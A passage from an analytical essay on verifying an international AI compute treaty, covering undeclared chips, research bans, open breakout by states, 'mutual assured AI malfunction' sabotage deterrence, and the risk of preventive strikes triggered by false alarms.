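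Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that an international agency lower the computation limit to compensate for better algorithms. That would work for declared datacentres, but it would not help inspectors find 13 undeclared chips. MIRI's 16-chip limit would have to fall below a single H100 within three years to keep pace with algorithms that improve threefold annually. Inspectors would then have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

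They therefore want to ban research on better training methods and more efficient AI chips. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to interview and keep track of. Whistleblowers would receive protection and asylum. But a single discovery can be worth years of gradual progress. One study estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven.

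AI has made the research ban harder to enforce since MIRI published the draft. The draft assumes that existing models cannot contribute much to building their successors, so inspectors only have to distinguish training from inference. METR has since estimated that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A violator could give research tasks to existing models on declared chips, and inspectors would see only permitted inference. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if AI could automate much of its own development, inference would need controls too, and that these would be more invasive.

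The United States and China could also each block an urgent inspection of a suspected site on their own territory. These "challenge inspections" require consensus in an Executive Council that initially consists of those two countries. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would still have spies and satellites, but a government hiding a project might accept the suspicion to keep inspectors from finding proof.

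Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control in their contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House. Military and civilian AI often look the same, so inspectors would have to examine both closely, and doing so would reveal military and commercial secrets. MIRI's cap avoids part of this problem because it counts operations regardless of their purpose, but inspectors would still have to see the code and data of any run above 10²² FLOP.

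### Breaking out in the open

A state could also expel the inspectors and train in its declared datacentres. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. The draft requires a year's notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must give up its large clusters or destroy them. A state leaving to race would have little reason to comply. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

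Dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would make an open breakout take longer, perhaps a decade or more. But it would also slow everyone else's response to a hidden one. If a violator progressed at a tenth of the ordinary speed and was discovered after a year, it would lead by 1.5 months of ordinary progress if the others could restart in three months. If they first had to spend five years rebuilding their chip industry, it would lead by 7.2 months.

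MIRI's draft keeps the chips running, mainly so that people can continue using existing AI. It mentions stronger safeguards that governments could add, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. The switches would make open breakout much less attractive, but each country would have to trust that the other could not trigger them for some other reason.

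### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also deter a breakout by threatening to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. MAIM would work as follows:

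1. A state learns, usually through spies, that a rival's AI project may soon give the rival lasting dominance.
2. It concludes that letting the project finish would threaten its survival, because the rival might use the AI against it or lose control of the AI.
3. It disrupts the project, first by covertly tampering with training, then if necessary by openly attacking computer systems or power supplies, and as a last resort by bombing datacentres.
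4. Because rivals expect this response, they do not attempt to gain dominance in the first place.

The threat of sabotage could reinforce an agreement or deter secret training without one. A developer that expected saboteurs to ruin its project before it was finished would have little to gain by starting.

Sabotage is difficult because saboteurs have to detect a secret project and stop it before it succeeds. Bombing the datacentre afterwards will not remove a finished model that the owner has copied elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains that MAIM differs in this way from nuclear deterrence, which rests on retaliation. A nuclear attack is obvious, and the victim can respond afterwards.

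*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, gives reasons to doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. METR's work supports this doubt. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR's staff could only roughly estimate how much faster the company was improving its models, and a foreign spy would probably know less.

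The essay also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This objection applies more strongly to stopping all of a rival's AI work than to stopping one large training run, which may depend on a few sites. But the victim could resume the run from a saved copy at another site. This would be easier for the United States than for China, which has far fewer large AI datacentres, so the threat would deter the United States less.

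*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, governments would consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, but they can choose how stable to make the situation. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes more transparency about datacentres to help with detection. To limit escalation, it recommends that states explain in advance how they would respond to different actions, and build datacentres far from cities.

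These measures would help with known datacentres but not with secret ones, which matter most for breakout. Barnett and Scher also note that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep models away from terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to observe and sabotage them. When a company improves its security against theft, it makes the threat of sabotage less reliable.

### Attacking before the window closes

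Fear of a breakout could itself start a war, because a state that believes its rival is months away from an unstoppable lead may think it has to attack now or lose the chance. Burdette and Demelash consider this motive in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, along with the opposite one, in which a state goes to war to secure the advantages of AI for itself.

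Attacks on datacentres are already a practical concern. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The security analyst Jacob Stokes has written that the United States should consider striking Chinese datacentres if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what it can do. Even if no AI could disarm a nuclear power, leaders might attack a rival they expected to build one that could. Threatening to destroy their AI projects in return might not deter them, because a state that is losing the race has less to lose from such an exchange. Mueller adds that attackers who use hackers or saboteurs may hope to remain anonymous.

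False alarms make this especially dangerous. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of cheating in any given year. Intelligence agencies detect 80% of real violations, but also report a violation in 10% of the years when the rival is honest. An alarm then has only a 30% chance of being real. If inspections reduced false alarms to 1% of honest years, that chance would rise to 81%. Inspections therefore protect honest states from attack as well as exposing dishonest ones.

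MIRI's draft gives an accused state up to five days to explain itself. Other parties can request a challenge inspection without waiting for the explanation, and once the council approves one, the state has up to 24 hours to admit inspectors. But the draft sets no deadline for the council's decision, and a state with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. Another government might not wait for the inspection process if it doubted that the process would finish before the training run did.

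The draft allows any party to use "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and airstrikes, as a last resort against a state that appears to be building superintelligence. Other parties promise not to treat a measured attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and a promise not to retaliate would mean much less if the target were China or the United States, which do.

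Gathering chips at declared sites would also make a first strike easier. MIRI regards this as an advantage, because other states could quickly disable a violator's clusters. But a violator could also use the declared locations to destroy its rivals' ability to restart training. Schelling warned of a similar danger in plans to store nuclear warheads away from their missiles under international inspection. An attacker would know where the warheads were and could disable many missiles by hitting a few storage sites.

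China might see little reason to attack an American project even if it expected to lose the race. Mueller suggests that Beijing might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal what it could and put the technology to use faster. This strategy is more plausible while followers are only months behind. Waiting would look much riskier if each month brought years' worth of ordinary progress.

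Governments can also reduce the reward for breaking out by making themselves harder to harm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the race takes. These measures would not prevent secret training, but a government confident that it could survive a rival's temporary lead would have less reason to bomb a datacentre on a 30% chance that an alarm about secret training was real.
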